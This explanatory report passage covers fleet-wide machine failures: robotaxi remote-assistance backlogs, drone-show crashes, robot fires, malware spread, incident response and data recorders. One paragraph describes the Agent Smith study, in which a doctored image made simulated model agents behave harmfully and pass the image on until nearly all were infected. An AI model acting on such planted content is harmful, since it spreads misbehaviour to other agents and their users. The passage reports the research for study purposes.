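Waymo has not published how many requests its cars made or how quickly staff answered them, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and each asks for help once an hour. Twelve helpers who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 1,440 an hour, so 800 requests keep them busy a little more than half the time.

When the traffic lights go out, each car sends six requests an hour, for a total of 4,800. The backlog then grows by 4,800 − 1,440 = 3,360 requests an hour, or 56 a minute.

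It can't keep growing at that rate, because a car that is waiting for an answer has stopped and makes no further requests. The backlog levels off when the cars still driving make just as many requests as the helpers can answer:

cars still driving = 1,440 ÷ requests per driving car per hour.

If each driving car makes six requests an hour, 240 cars are driving and 560 are standing still. The 240 cars make 1,440 requests an hour, so each request takes 560 ÷ 1,440 of an hour, or about 23 minutes, to get through the queue. Most of the queue builds up quickly, with about 350 cars waiting after the first ten minutes.

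| Requests per driving car per hour | Cars standing still | Time until an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 7 | about half a minute |
| 2 | 80 | about 3 minutes |
| 3 | 320 | about 13 minutes |
| 6 | 560 | about 23 minutes |

The helpers keep up until each car requests help 1.8 times an hour. The operator sees hardly any delay before that point, but at a slightly higher rate dozens of cars block the road. A threshold like this would fit the afternoon in San Francisco, when a sudden jam followed five fairly quiet hours. But the sun also set at about 5 pm that day, and darkness may have made the intersections harder to read.

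Even after the lights come back and each car returns to one request an hour, the helpers still need about 38 minutes to clear the 560 waiting cars, unless the software withdraws requests that no longer need an answer.

An operator can add helpers or cut the number of requests. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Waymo mainly chose to cut requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the reason for the dark signals and reduces their need to request help. It also has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

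In the example, doubling the helpers to 24 leaves 320 cars stopped, and so does halving the requests to three an hour. Clearing the backlog would take 40 helpers, and a company can find 28 more trained people in ten minutes only if they are already on call. A new setting that reduces requests can reach all the cars much faster, but the cars then cross more dark intersections without a helper's input, and a blackout setting helps only in a blackout. Extra staff can handle an emergency that nobody foresaw, though they can also make mistakes, as a remote assistant in Austin did when a Waymo car sent a request about a school bus.

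Waymo told the March hearing that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents but could not give numbers. At the time, it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. On July 4, 2026, with the power on, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked the state for rules that cover extraordinary as well as normal conditions.

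### How 96 robots kept working

The robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* depended on their network more than any robotaxi does, because they could not make any planned movement without the servers. In a run of almost eight hours, 22 of the 96 robots had a total of 30 recorded fault incidents. Nineteen began in computing or the network, nine in hardware such as joints and batteries, and two with robots that were not ready to start. The fleet lost 8.3 of 660 robot-hours to these incidents, the 1.3 percent mentioned earlier.

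The losses stayed small because the designers kept one robot's problems from affecting the others. All the robots' requests went into a common pool, and any free server program could answer any of them. The programs handled requests in batches to save computing time, but they sent off a partly filled batch after a time limit so that a working robot did not have to wait for a stalled one.

When a robot's control program stopped responding, the system could not determine whether it had crashed or was only slow. In either case, the system shut the program down and started a new one on the same robot, losing one unfinished attempt at the task. Restarting was risky because the servers might still send a movement calculated for the old program, and the arm or the objects could have moved since then. Every request and reply therefore carried the identity of the program that had made the request,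 and the new program discarded replies meant for the old one.

In the ten minutes after a typical fault, the fleet completed 99 percent as many attempts as in the ten minutes before, and the figure never fell below 88 percent in the 14 cases that the researchers could compare. They also used the recorded timings to estimate what would have happened if every fault had forced a restart of the whole fleet. The fleet would have completed 92 percent of its attempts with two-minute restarts, 86 percent with five-minute restarts and 74 percent with ten-minute restarts.

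Restarting the whole fleet after every fault wastes a larger share of time as the fleet grows. If faults come T minutes apart and each restart takes R minutes, the robots can work T ÷ (T + R) of the time. Here T was about 22 minutes, so with ten-minute restarts the robots could have worked about 69 percent of the time, somewhat less than the estimate from the recordings. A fleet twice the size would have a fault every 11 minutes and could work about 52 percent of the time. If only the affected robot restarts, the share of time lost is the same at any fleet size.

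One fault did stop several robots at once. A computer ran out of memory, and four robots with consecutive numbers, which presumably shared it, stopped within two minutes of each other and did not return before the run ended more than an hour later. The fault affected only the robots on that computer.

The experiment is weaker evidence about an outage like the one reported in Wuhan. All 96 robots reached the servers over a single link, and none of the recorded incidents took down that link or all the servers at once. If one had, every robot would have run out of instructions, however well the system restarted individual programs. A stopped robot arm also doesn't block anyone's way. The median computing or network fault lasted 15 minutes, and the researchers lost some data, but 15 minutes would be a long time for a car to block a traffic lane.

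The human operators were the one shared service that stopped for all 96 robots. When the operators took an hour for lunch, every robot stood idle. The fleet lost 96 robot-hours that way, more than 11 times as many as it lost to all the faults.

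## Failures that spread from one machine to another

In the San Francisco blackout, cars stopped because they were all waiting for the same overloaded staff. A failure can also pass directly from one machine to another. A machine can hit, block or burn its neighbor, or send a wrong message that other machines act on. Malicious code can copy itself from one machine to others.

Drone displays provide the best evidence on how failures spread through physical contact, because hundreds of drones fly close together and record their flights. Each drone follows its own list of timed positions. In a display in Melbourne, the drones flew as little as 1.5 m apart and had no sensors to detect one another, so only accurate positioning and timing kept them from colliding.

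### Melbourne, July 14, 2023

The Australian Traffic Network launched 500 drones for a show at Victoria Harbour. Within minutes, 427 of them were in the water. Divers later recovered 236. Two years later, in July 2025, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau published its final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, which identified wind as the main cause.

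The manufacturer, Damoda, set a wind limit of 8 m/s. Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured 7 m/s at ground level, and the pilot pointed out that the wind was probably stronger at the altitude where the drones would fly. The company's wind plan let the pilot send up a single drone to check, but neither the pilot nor the copilot knew that the plan was among the papers for the event.

They were also short of time. The harbor was closed to boats for only 15 minutes, and the operator said the harbor authority had refused a later slot. A boat's mast stood in the drones' path, so the pilot spent 18 of the last 30 minutes moving the show with a software function they had never used. The copilot, who was also the company's chief pilot, thought the conditions were suitable. The pilot answered "terrified" to the last item on the checklist, which asked about the pilot's confidence.

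| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:30:15 pm | The pilot gives the launch command, which starts a ten-second countdown |
| About 6:30:40 | 45 drones report errors |
| About 6:31:10 | 78 more drones are out of position |
| 6:31:11 | The swarm automatically starts moving toward the show area |
| 6:31:33 | The pilot sees drones at the top falling into others |
| 6:31:48 | A command to hold position reaches all drones still connected |
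| 6:32:30 to 6:32:50 | The control computer loses contact with almost 400 drones |
| About 6:40 | The last working drone returns |

The wind passed the limit within seconds of takeoff. As the drones moved out over the water, it rose from 8.3 to 18.5 m/s in 40 seconds. The control screen showed these readings in its top right corner throughout, but neither pilot knew they were there. Damoda had added the display in a new version of its software, and the operator had not formally trained its pilots on that version. The software gave no alert when the wind passed the limit. Both pilots told investigators that they would have ended the show if they had noticed the reading. ATSB's news release *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) reports that Damoda was considering adding an alert.

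### How many drones the wind brought down, and how many the collisions

The ATSB concludes that most of the drones came down because they could not produce enough lift in the wind, though it does not break down the 427 losses by cause. Damoda analyzed the flight logs and found motors at full throttle and drones tilted by as much as 53 degrees. A drone leans into the wind to hold its position, which turns part of its thrust sideways. At 53 degrees, only about 60 percent of the thrust (the cosine of the angle) holds the drone up. Most of the drones were trying to hold position, as the pilot had commanded, when they sank toward the harbor.

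Damoda had an interest in blaming the weather, and the onboard logs came only from drones that had stayed out of the water. But other evidence supports its conclusion. An airport about 11 km away recorded gusts of 13 to 15 m/s, and the first position errors appeared before any reported collision.

In this accident, the failure spread from drone to drone through collisions. Security cameras recorded drones from the upper layers falling into the lower ones and hitting other drones. Nobody has published a count of these collisions. Damoda found that up to 397 drones were out of position at the same moment, but subtracting this from the 427 lost doesn't show that collisions caused the other 30 losses. The total number out of position over the whole accident could be higher than 397, and the 397 may include drones knocked aside by others, because they report the same error as drones pushed away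 by the wind.

Many of the drones hit by others would probably have come down anyway, because the wind reached more than twice their limit. A collision added to the losses only if the drone it hit could otherwise have stayed in the air. Some could have, since 73 drones did not end up in the water.

Safety functions probably account for a few more losses. At least 11 drones crossed the geofence, a virtual boundary around the show. A drone that crosses it tries to fly back and shuts off its motors if it can't. The copilot also shut down one drone that was flying away.

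The connections failed only after more than 400 drones had reported errors, so this failure could not have started the accident. It did leave the pilot unable to send further commands to most of the swarm. Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay* still attributes the loss of the drones in Melbourne to connection issues.

Even with a good connection, the pilot had no easy way to bring the drones back. Each drone can return to its launch point by itself, but it can't avoid obstacles on the way. The ATSB explains that ordering the whole swarm home would probably have caused many collisions.

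The falling drones could also have endangered the public. The operator's rules required at least 70 m between the show area and bystanders, but the pilot's setup left about 47 to 54 m. The ATSB calculated that the distance should have been more than 100 m in winds of twice the drones' limit. The short distance did not contribute to the accident, and nobody was reported hurt.

### Orlando, December 21, 2024

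The company Sky Elements laid out 500 drones for a holiday show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, and removed two that were not working properly. The wind was only about 3 m/s, so most of the drones could fly normally. After takeoff, the layers rose unevenly, drones collided, and one flew into the audience and struck a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described two mistakes in preparing the flight in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. The crew had not sent the drones the file with their final flight paths, and the center of the show was not properly aligned. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), the board's final report of September 15, 2026 gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to place the center of the show over the launch site. The center was about 5 m off, which made the software assign drones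 to the wrong flight paths. WDBO does not mention the unsent file. The two findings may be connected, because correcting the center helps only if the drones receive the correction.

The danger came from the wrong assignments. Moving every drone by the same 5 m would not alone have caused collisions, because the distances between them would have stayed the same. Suppose, for example, that drones stand 1 m apart and the software gives each starting position in the air to the nearest free drone on the ground. If the center is 5 m too far east, most positions go to a drone five places away. The positions beyond the eastern edge of the grid have no drone below them, so they go to the drones left over at the western edge, which have to cross the whole formation.

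Updating only part of a fleet can cause the same kind of trouble. WDBO reports that when the crew adjusted the center, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change. The two drones still using the old center could have crossed the paths of the others, but the mismatch did no harm if they were the two that the crew removed before the show.

The crew had also entered the show's heading about 7 degrees wrong, which brought the show about 18 m closer to the spectators. A 7-degree turn moves a point 150 m from the pivot by about 18 m. Sky Elements had reduced the geofence buffer from 5 m to 1 m twelve days earlier, but the pilot's laptop still had the old setting, which left a smaller safety area.

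FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the drone that hit the boy climbed to about 138 feet (42 m), hovered briefly and came down after a "falling impact", apparently a collision with a falling drone. It reached 66 miles per hour before it crossed the geofence and was still moving at about 45 miles per hour when it hit him. Even without air resistance, an object dropped from 42 m would reach only 64 miles per hour, so the motors were probably still driving the drone.

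Investigators found that the pilot had lost control of 43 drones. Searchers recovered 43, and another five probably fell into the lake, which would bring the losses to 48, or about one drone in ten. The pilot judged that pausing the show and bringing back the remaining drones would be more dangerous than letting them finish. They completed the show and landed safely.

Most of the Orlando losses therefore seem to have come from collisions, while most of the Melbourne losses came from the wind. In Orlando, a drone could still fly if it had not been sent across another's path and no falling drone hit it. The published accounts do not separate the drones that collided because their paths were wrong from those that were then struck by falling drones, and only the second group counts as losses that spread from one machine to another.

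The final report also criticized Sky Elements for having no formal process for a second person to check the show's settings. FOX 35 Orlando reports that the company accepted the findings and now requires two certified pilots, a signed checklist and an independent check of the settings at every show.

### Sydney, May 25, 2026

A drone show over Cockle Bay in Sydney lost 89 drones on the second night of its planned run at the Vivid Sydney festival. The show used up to 1,000 drones. The operator, Skymagic, blamed a change in the radio frequency that the drones used during takeoff (Clarke, 2026, *Nearly 100 drones crash into Sydney Harbour as light show malfunctions*). The company said that the change made the drones' positions less accurate and that some of them then started an emergency landing.

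If Skymagic's explanation is right, the drone incident was mainly a common-cause failure. A harbor worker quoted by Republic World, who saw some drones drop into the water soon after the first picture formed and then more, called it "a cascading failure". But drones that lose accurate positioning at slightly different times also land one after another, even if none affects any other.

The same worker also thought the drones had strayed well outside their zone, and said that one came down within meters of people. Skymagic says in Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour* that no drone left the safety boundary. A drone could have landed that close to people without crossing the boundary if they were standing near it. Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* (2026) reports that the festival dropped the show the following week.

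The ATSB (2026) opened an inquiry and was still collecting evidence when it described the inquiry. The bureau lists collisions with water and the ground, but no injuries, and classifies the event partly as a data-link problem. That classification fits Skymagic's account, but it dates from the start of the inquiry and is not a finding. The bureau planned to publish its report in the last quarter of 2026 but had not done so by early December.

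### Warehouse robots and fire

A collision between warehouse robots can start a fire that does more damage than the impact. In July 2021, a fire broke out at a warehouse of the British online grocer Ocado in Erith, southeast London, where robots run on top of a large grid of storage boxes. Ocado said three robots had collided on the grid. The fire damaged less than 1 percent of the grid, by the company's account, but it interrupted work at the whole site. Ocado did not say publicly why the robots collided, so it is unclear whether they shared a fault.

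A single robot can also start such a fire. In February 2019, an electrical fault at a robot's charging point started a fire that destroyed Ocado's warehouse in Andover, in southern England. No collision was involved. The other robots had nothing wrong with them, but they were in the same building. Fire can therefore spread between machines that run different software.

### Wrong messages that other machines act on

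The drones in Melbourne flew their routes independently, so one drone's mistake could not mislead another. Many other fleets share information. Suppose a delivery robot mistakes a reflection for a hole and adds the hole to a map that all the robots use. The others then avoid a safe pavement, and some of them crowd into the next street and block it, even though their own cameras and software may be working correctly. Repairing the first robot does not solve the problem, because the false hole is still on the map.

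Robots can check each other's reports. One that passes the reported place can inspect the pavement with its own camera and delete a false entry. But if it runs the same model and arrives while the pavement is still wet, it may make the same mistake and appear to confirm the report.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) measured how errors pass between software agents working together on tasks such as programming and translation. When the researchers put mistakes into some agents' work, the whole team's performance fell by an average of about 6 to 24 percent, depending on how the agents were organized. Teams did best when one agent directed others that could also discuss the work among themselves. Adding an agent to review messages, or letting agents challenge one another, restored much of the lost performance.

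These results concern small teams with a few bad members. They show that one agent's error can affect the work of other agents, and that message routing makes a large difference. They do not give a rate of spread for a fleet of thousands.

### Malicious code

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in several four-legged and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. They warned that a compromised robot could, without human help, take over others of the affected models within short radio range. Unitree said soon afterward that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out. There is no known case of malicious code spreading from robot to robot in ordinary use.

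Similar code has spread widely among simpler devices. In 2016 a program called Mirai took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers, many of which still had their factory passwords. Each infected device helped find others to infect. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) estimated that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. Robots are often harder to reach from the internet than home cameras, but a flaw shared by one maker's whole range could let malicious code spread among them in the same way.

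An attack can look like an ordinary accident, so investigators sometimes have to rule it out. In Melbourne, the ATSB considered whether somebody had taken control of the drones, but found only the pilot's commands and the drones' own automatic ones. The drones also reported that they were out of position, which they probably would not have done if an attacker had given them new target positions.

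### When a failure keeps spreading

Epidemiologists use a simple rule for whether an infection will grow, and it also applies to machines. Let R be the average number of other machines to which each affected machine passes the failure. If R is above 1, the number of affected machines tends to grow. If R is below 1, the spread dies out. For malicious code, a rough formula is

R = contacts × share of vulnerable machines × chance of infection per contact.

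The contacts are the other machines that an infected machine reaches before someone isolates it. The last term is the chance of infecting a machine that has the flaw.

Suppose that in a fleet of 1,000 robots, each infected robot reaches ten others and has a 30 percent chance of infecting each vulnerable one. If all the robots are identical and have the flaw, R, the average number of robots that each infected robot infects, is 10 × 1 × 0.3 = 3. One infected robot infects three more, which infect nine, which infect 27. If the fleet is instead split equally among four designs and only one has the flaw, R is 10 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

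The outcomes differ far more than the two values of R suggest. With R below 1, the average total number of infected robots is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R),

which gives four robots for the mixed fleet. In the identical fleet, growth slows as the code runs out of healthy robots to infect. If the robots meet at random and the outbreak does not die out by chance at the start, the share z that eventually becomes infected satisfies

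z = 1 − e^(−R × z).

For R = 3, z is about 0.94, which is about 940 of the 1,000 robots. The code would die out if fewer than a third of the robots were vulnerable, because R would then be below 1.

Gu, Zheng and colleagues tested this kind of spread in *Agent Smith* (2024), using up to a million simulated software agents that all ran the same model. The agents chatted in random pairs, and one agent in each pair showed the other a picture. The researchers gave a single agent a doctored picture that made agents behave harmfully and pass the picture on. It had infected almost all the agents after about 30 rounds of chats.

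They also worked out when the spread would stop. β is the chance that an infected agent infects the partner it shows a picture to, and γ is the chance that it recovers in a given round. An agent shows a picture in only half of its chats, so infections grow at first only if β ÷ 2 is greater than γ. R, as defined above, is β ÷ (2γ). Real agents do not usually chat with random partners, and the researchers had full access to the model when they made the picture. The experiment therefore shows how fast identical agents can infect one another under favorable conditions, but gives little evidence of how often this would happen in practice.

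The same rule describes collisions, although R then depends mainly on how closely the machines are packed. In Orlando, the chain of collisions ended with about nine-tenths of the drones still flying, which suggests that each falling drone brought down fewer than one other on average. The true split of causes is unknown, but if wrong paths had caused 24 of the 48 losses and falling drones the other 24, R would have been 0.5, since 24 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 48.

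An operator can lower R without changing the robots by isolating infected ones sooner. In the identical fleet, cutting each infected robot's contacts from ten to three would reduce R from 3 to 0.9. An outbreak that would have reached 940 robots would then stop, on average, after about ten.

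## The first hours: limiting the fleet and preserving the evidence

An operator usually has to act before anyone knows why a machine failed or whether the others have the same fault. It can keep the fleet running, restrict some operations, return the machines to an earlier software release, or stop them all. The choice also affects the evidence, because machines that keep running, restart or update overwrite their own records.

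### Four ways to respond

Keeping the fleet running makes sense if the failure was probably a one-off or did little harm. Stopping can make the roads more dangerous if passengers switch to human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) cites company figures of 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions in the same article that Waymo's software and cars keep changing. A suspect release may account for few of those miles, so the record is weak evidence that the release is safe. If the fleet keeps running, another machine may soon meet the same trigger, as the second Waymo car did in Phoenix within minutes.

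An operator can instead keep the machines away from situations where the failure seems possible. In November 2026, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept serving ordinary streets. In April, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, it had barred its cars from more flood-prone fast roads on the same day that one detected a flooded lane and drove on. This approach keeps most of the service running, but it works only if the operator guesses the trigger correctly and the machines can avoid it. Water can cover a road that nobody marked as flood-prone. Restrictions also move machines elsewhere, so cars that leave the freeway will meet more pedestrians and school buses.

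Returning to an earlier release removes a fault only if a recent change introduced it, and it brings back every fault that engineers have repaired since. The old release may also be incompatible with the current maps, settings or hardware, and Tai's experiment showed how badly a sound model performs with the wrong settings. Machines that are switched off or out of contact stay on the newer release, so the fleet ends up running both.

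Stopping the whole fleet ends exposure to any fault that matters only while the robots are moving, but it also shuts down the service. Operators can order cars to finish their rides and park, pull over at the next suitable place, or halt where they are. Halting in place is the fastest option and often the most dangerous, as passengers found on Wuhan's elevated highways. Drones in the air pose the same problem, as pilots found in Melbourne and Orlando.

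*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission has since amended, required a driverless vehicle making a fallback stop to come to a standstill "in the safest possible place", considering the traffic and the road. The vehicle normally had to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At that limit, stopping from 50 km/h takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 m. The vehicle could drive off only after its own checks or an operator had confirmed that the cause of the stop was gone.

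These requirements are harder to meet when many cars stop at once. If 500 cars look for a safe place together, they may compete for the same few shoulders and parking bays. If each car takes two minutes to check, twelve staff would need about 83 minutes to release all 500. Automatic checks are faster, but a software fault that caused the stop might also affect them.

### Comparing the harm of continuing with the harm of stopping

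The operator can estimate the harm of each option up to the next review and choose the lowest total. For a fleet that keeps running,

expected harm per hour = P × N × f × H,

where P is the chance that the fleet shares the fault, N is the number of occasions per hour on which the failure could occur, f is the chance of failure on each occasion if the fault is shared, and H is the average harm per failure. For a stopped fleet,

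expected harm = harm caused by stopping + hourly loss of service × hours stopped.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. A robotaxi has driven into a street closed for roadworks. The operator sees an even chance that the other cars would do the same. The fleet meets 40 closed streets an hour, and cars with the fault would enter one in 20 of them. An entry causes $20,000 of harm on average, since most do no damage and a few injure a worker. Continuing therefore costs 0.5 × 40 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $20,000 an hour. Engineers expect to know more in six hours, and the operator makes these estimates for the alternatives:

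- Keeping the cars out of districts with roadworks avoids 90 percent of the closed streets and loses $3,000 of service an hour.
- The earlier release has a 50 percent chance of containing the same fault. Its old, since repaired faults would cost $4,000 an hour, and installing it costs $6,000.
- Stopping the fleet loses $15,000 of service an hour. If the cars first finish their rides, they cause another $5,000 of expected harm on the way, and staff to park them cost $5,000.
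- Halting every car on the spot avoids both of those costs but causes $100,000 of harm through blocked roads and rear-end collisions.

| Option | Cost per hour | One-time cost | Total over six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | $20,000 | none | $120,000 |
| Restrict | $5,000 | none | $30,000 |
| Return to the earlier release | $14,000 | $6,000 | $90,000 |
| Finish rides and park | $15,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
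| Halt on the spot | $15,000 | $100,000 | $190,000 |

Restricting is by far the best option here, but that depends on how much harm a single entry does. If the other numbers stay the same, the operator should keep running without restrictions when an entry costs less than about $3,300, and restrict when it costs between that and $220,000. Between $220,000 and $380,000, the cars should finish their rides and park. Above $380,000, they should stop where they are.

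The benefit of the restriction also depends on whether the guess about the cause is right. Suppose the cars are confused by a type of traffic cone common all over the city, and avoiding the roadworks districts removes only 10 percent of the danger. The restriction then costs $126,000 over six hours, slightly more than doing nothing.

The operator needs to recalculate whenever it learns something new. A second car entering a closed street might raise the chance of a shared fault from 50 percent to nearly 100, which would nearly double the expected cost of continuing. Stopping cars where they are does less harm at 3 am than in rush hour. Putting a price on injuries takes judgment, and the operator isn't neutral, because it bears the lost fares while roadworkers and other drivers bear much of the physical risk.

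### What to save before anything restarts

The server's log of commands and each car's record of its connection could probably show which explanation of the Wuhan stoppage is right. Both records are easy to lose in the rush to get cars moving again.

| What to save | What it can show | How operators commonly lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | What the machine could detect | New recordings replace old ones |
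| Software and model version | Which release was running | An automatic update installs overnight |
| Settings and calibration | How the software converted outputs into movements | A technician recalibrates the machine first |
| Map version | Whether the map showed the closure | The server sends a new map |
| Server logs | Which commands and replies went out, and when | Scheduled deletion, or a server restart |
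| Network state | Whether the machine had a connection | The connection recovers and nobody logged the gap |
| Remote-assistance exchanges | What the machine asked and what the person answered | The company keeps the answer but not the video the person saw |
| Clock offsets | The true order of events on different machines | A restart resets the clock |
| Records from machines that did not fail | How often the same situation ended well | Nobody asks for them in time |

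If the robots exchange messages, those messages are also evidence to preserve. *In-vehicle data recording, storage and access management in autonomous vehicles* (2018) points out that a message from another vehicle can influence what a car does, so reconstructing an event may depend on identifying the sender correctly. Without the messages, a robot that avoided a safe pavement because the shared map showed a false hole would seem to have failed by itself.

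Overwriting is the most common way to lose data. Once a recorder with a fixed capacity is full, each new record replaces the oldest one. A recorder that holds 10,000 records and writes ten a second keeps only the last 17 minutes or so. If the robot waits half an hour for a technician with its recorder running, its records of the failure will be gone before the technician arrives.

Switching the machine off at once can also destroy evidence, because some recorders hold the latest data in temporary memory that needs power. Staff should set the machine to stop overwriting data, then copy the data to permanent storage, and only then cut the power. Operators can program the machines to take the first two steps automatically after any fallback stop.

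Technicians need to check clocks before a restart because a difference of a second can make an effect appear to come before its cause. Suppose a server's log shows a stop command at 9:00:01 and a car's log shows the car braking at 9:00:00. The car seems to have braked by itself, but if its clock was two seconds slow, it braked after the command. A technician can measure the difference by sending a message from the car to a reference clock and back. If the message leaves at 10:00:00.0 and returns at 10:00:00.2 by the car's clock, it probably reached the reference clock at about 10:00:00.1, assuming it took equally long in both directions. If the reference clock read 10:00:02.1 at that moment, the car's clock is two seconds slow.

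Records from machines that did not fail are the easiest to forget, since nobody has complained about those machines. If 12 cars entered closed streets, the likely fault would be quite different if only 15 cars had encountered a closure than if 3,000 had. Healthy machines can also be the only source of onboard logs, as in Melbourne.

### What crash recorders save

A crash data recorder, which nearly all new cars have, saves measurements such as speed, braking and throttle position from the seconds before a crash. US rules have required 5 seconds of data at two readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) phases in 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or 200 readings of each measurement instead of 10. The phase-in runs from September 2028 to September 2031 for most manufacturers. NHTSA's research had found that five seconds of data often didn't cover the critical maneuvers when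 cars crashed at intersections or left the road.

Manufacturers had asked for the delay, arguing that longer recordings need more memory and larger backup power supplies to save the data if the car loses power in the crash. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US safety group, replied that the change needed little more than a software update and a small amount of memory. NHTSA gave the manufacturers more time but kept the 20-second requirement.

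The rule applies only to vehicles that have a crash recorder. Recording starts when a shock passes a threshold or when a device such as an airbag fires. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane without being hit, or drives into roadworks without touching anything, would normally leave no data in its recorder. After a mass stoppage like Wuhan's, the recorder would be useful mainly for investigating the collisions that followed.

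### Storage systems for automated driving

*Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes crash recorders, which store data around an event, from storage systems for automated driving, which continuously store particular data about the driving system, such as whether it or a human was in control.

The EU regulation, as adopted in 2022, requires an automated driving system to log events that include switching the system on or off, requests to a remote operator and the operator's inputs, emergency maneuvers, detected collisions, fallback stops and system failures. Each entry must include the date, time, position and software version, and the reason where appropriate. The data must remain readable if the main power fails, and the manufacturer must protect them against tampering.

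The software version is especially valuable to an investigator of several failures because it shows at once whether the machines were running the same release. The log is less useful for explaining why a car misjudged a scene, since the required entries do not include camera images or the software's predictions about other vehicles.

Each car's clock may also be off by up to one second in either direction, so two cars' logs can disagree by up to two seconds. At 50 km/h a car covers 28 m in that time. If one car brakes hard and the next hits it a second later, the two logs alone may not show which event came first.

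The storage can also fill up faster than its designers expect. The regulation recommends room for 2,500 time-stamped entries, to cover six months of use, or about 14 a day. A car that requests help from a remote operator six times an hour, and gets an answer each time, makes 12 entries an hour. It would fill the storage in about nine days of continuous driving and then start losing its oldest entries.

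In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require vehicles to carry a data storage system (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). While the rules were a draft, the working group on recorders agreed to require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Such images could show whether a car misread a towed truck, but 14 seconds of them would reveal little about a car that waited 20 minutes for remote assistance.

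Fire-resistant storage was still unresolved at the group's February meeting, according to notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). Investigators also need to be able to read the data without relying on the manufacturer's tools. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes UN guidance under which anyone entitled to the data could retrieve them from the vehicle or a server through a publicly available standard interface.

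China has its own mandatory standard for these systems, GB 44497-2024. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the standard is meant for reconstructing accidents and helping to establish their causes.

### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a similar recorder for other robots in 2017 and called it an ethical black box. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), the recorder's main attraction is that it would record the robot's internal states as well as its movements before an accident. An investigator could then see why the robot had made a wrong decision.

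*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) later set out a draft standard for records kept by robots that interact with people. A record can contain the movement the software commanded and the movement the motor made, camera images, sound, battery level, wireless signal strength, and a code for the robot's decision with the reason for it. Comparing the commanded movement with the actual one helps investigators distinguish a bad decision from a faulty motor. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behavior. Each record includes the time on both the recorder's clock and the robot's, which preserves the offset between them.

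The draft standard requires only two pieces of operational data, the robot's time and a checksum, which is a number used to detect damaged records. The other operational fields are optional, so a robot could meet the standard without storing any decisions or images. The draft also has no dedicated field for the software release or model weights. Manufacturers can add their own fields, and this would be the first one to add for a fleet investigation.

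Researchers have tried the black box in staged accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which volunteers acted out an accident involving a person in a wearable robotic frame. Other volunteers, playing the investigators, interviewed the wearer and the witnesses and used the testimony together with the robot's log to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it. The trial involved only one robot and willing witnesses, whereas a fleet investigator may have hundreds of logs to line up and no witness to most of the failures.

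### Repairing quickly without erasing the evidence

An update that repairs the whole fleet within an hour can also destroy evidence in every robot. The operator can easily keep a copy of the old release on its own servers. But recent sensor data, calibration and local settings may exist only on the robots, and the update program may delete them to make room.

Restricting or parking the fleet gives the operator time to save the machines' recent data. Suppose each car holds 50 gigabytes of it and can upload 20 megabits a second. The upload would take about 5.6 hours. If restricting the fleet costs $5,000 an hour, as in the earlier example, that comes to about $28,000. Copying the same data to a protected part of the car's own disk, at 500 megabytes a second, takes less than two minutes. If the disk has room, an update program can therefore make this copy before installing the new software and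 delay the repair very little. The machines should be stopped somewhere safe during the copy and the installation.

Copies cannot replace everything, because some faults depend on a worn sensor or a loose connector. The operator should therefore keep the failed machines out of service without updating them, along with some that did not fail. One healthy car is enough to represent software that is identical in all of them. Hardware that varies requires more. If 5 percent of the cars have a faulty part, the chance that n cars chosen at random include at least one of them is

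1 − 0.95^n.

This is 64 percent with 20 cars and 95 percent with 60. Setting aside 60 cars is a small loss for a fleet of 4,000 but a serious one for a fleet of 100, whose operator would do better to check the parts records first.

European law addresses part of this conflict. According to *Article 73*, a page of the European Commission's guide to the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must investigate a serious incident without delay and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, but it does not need their permission. The wording does not make clear whether an urgent repair counts as an investigation.

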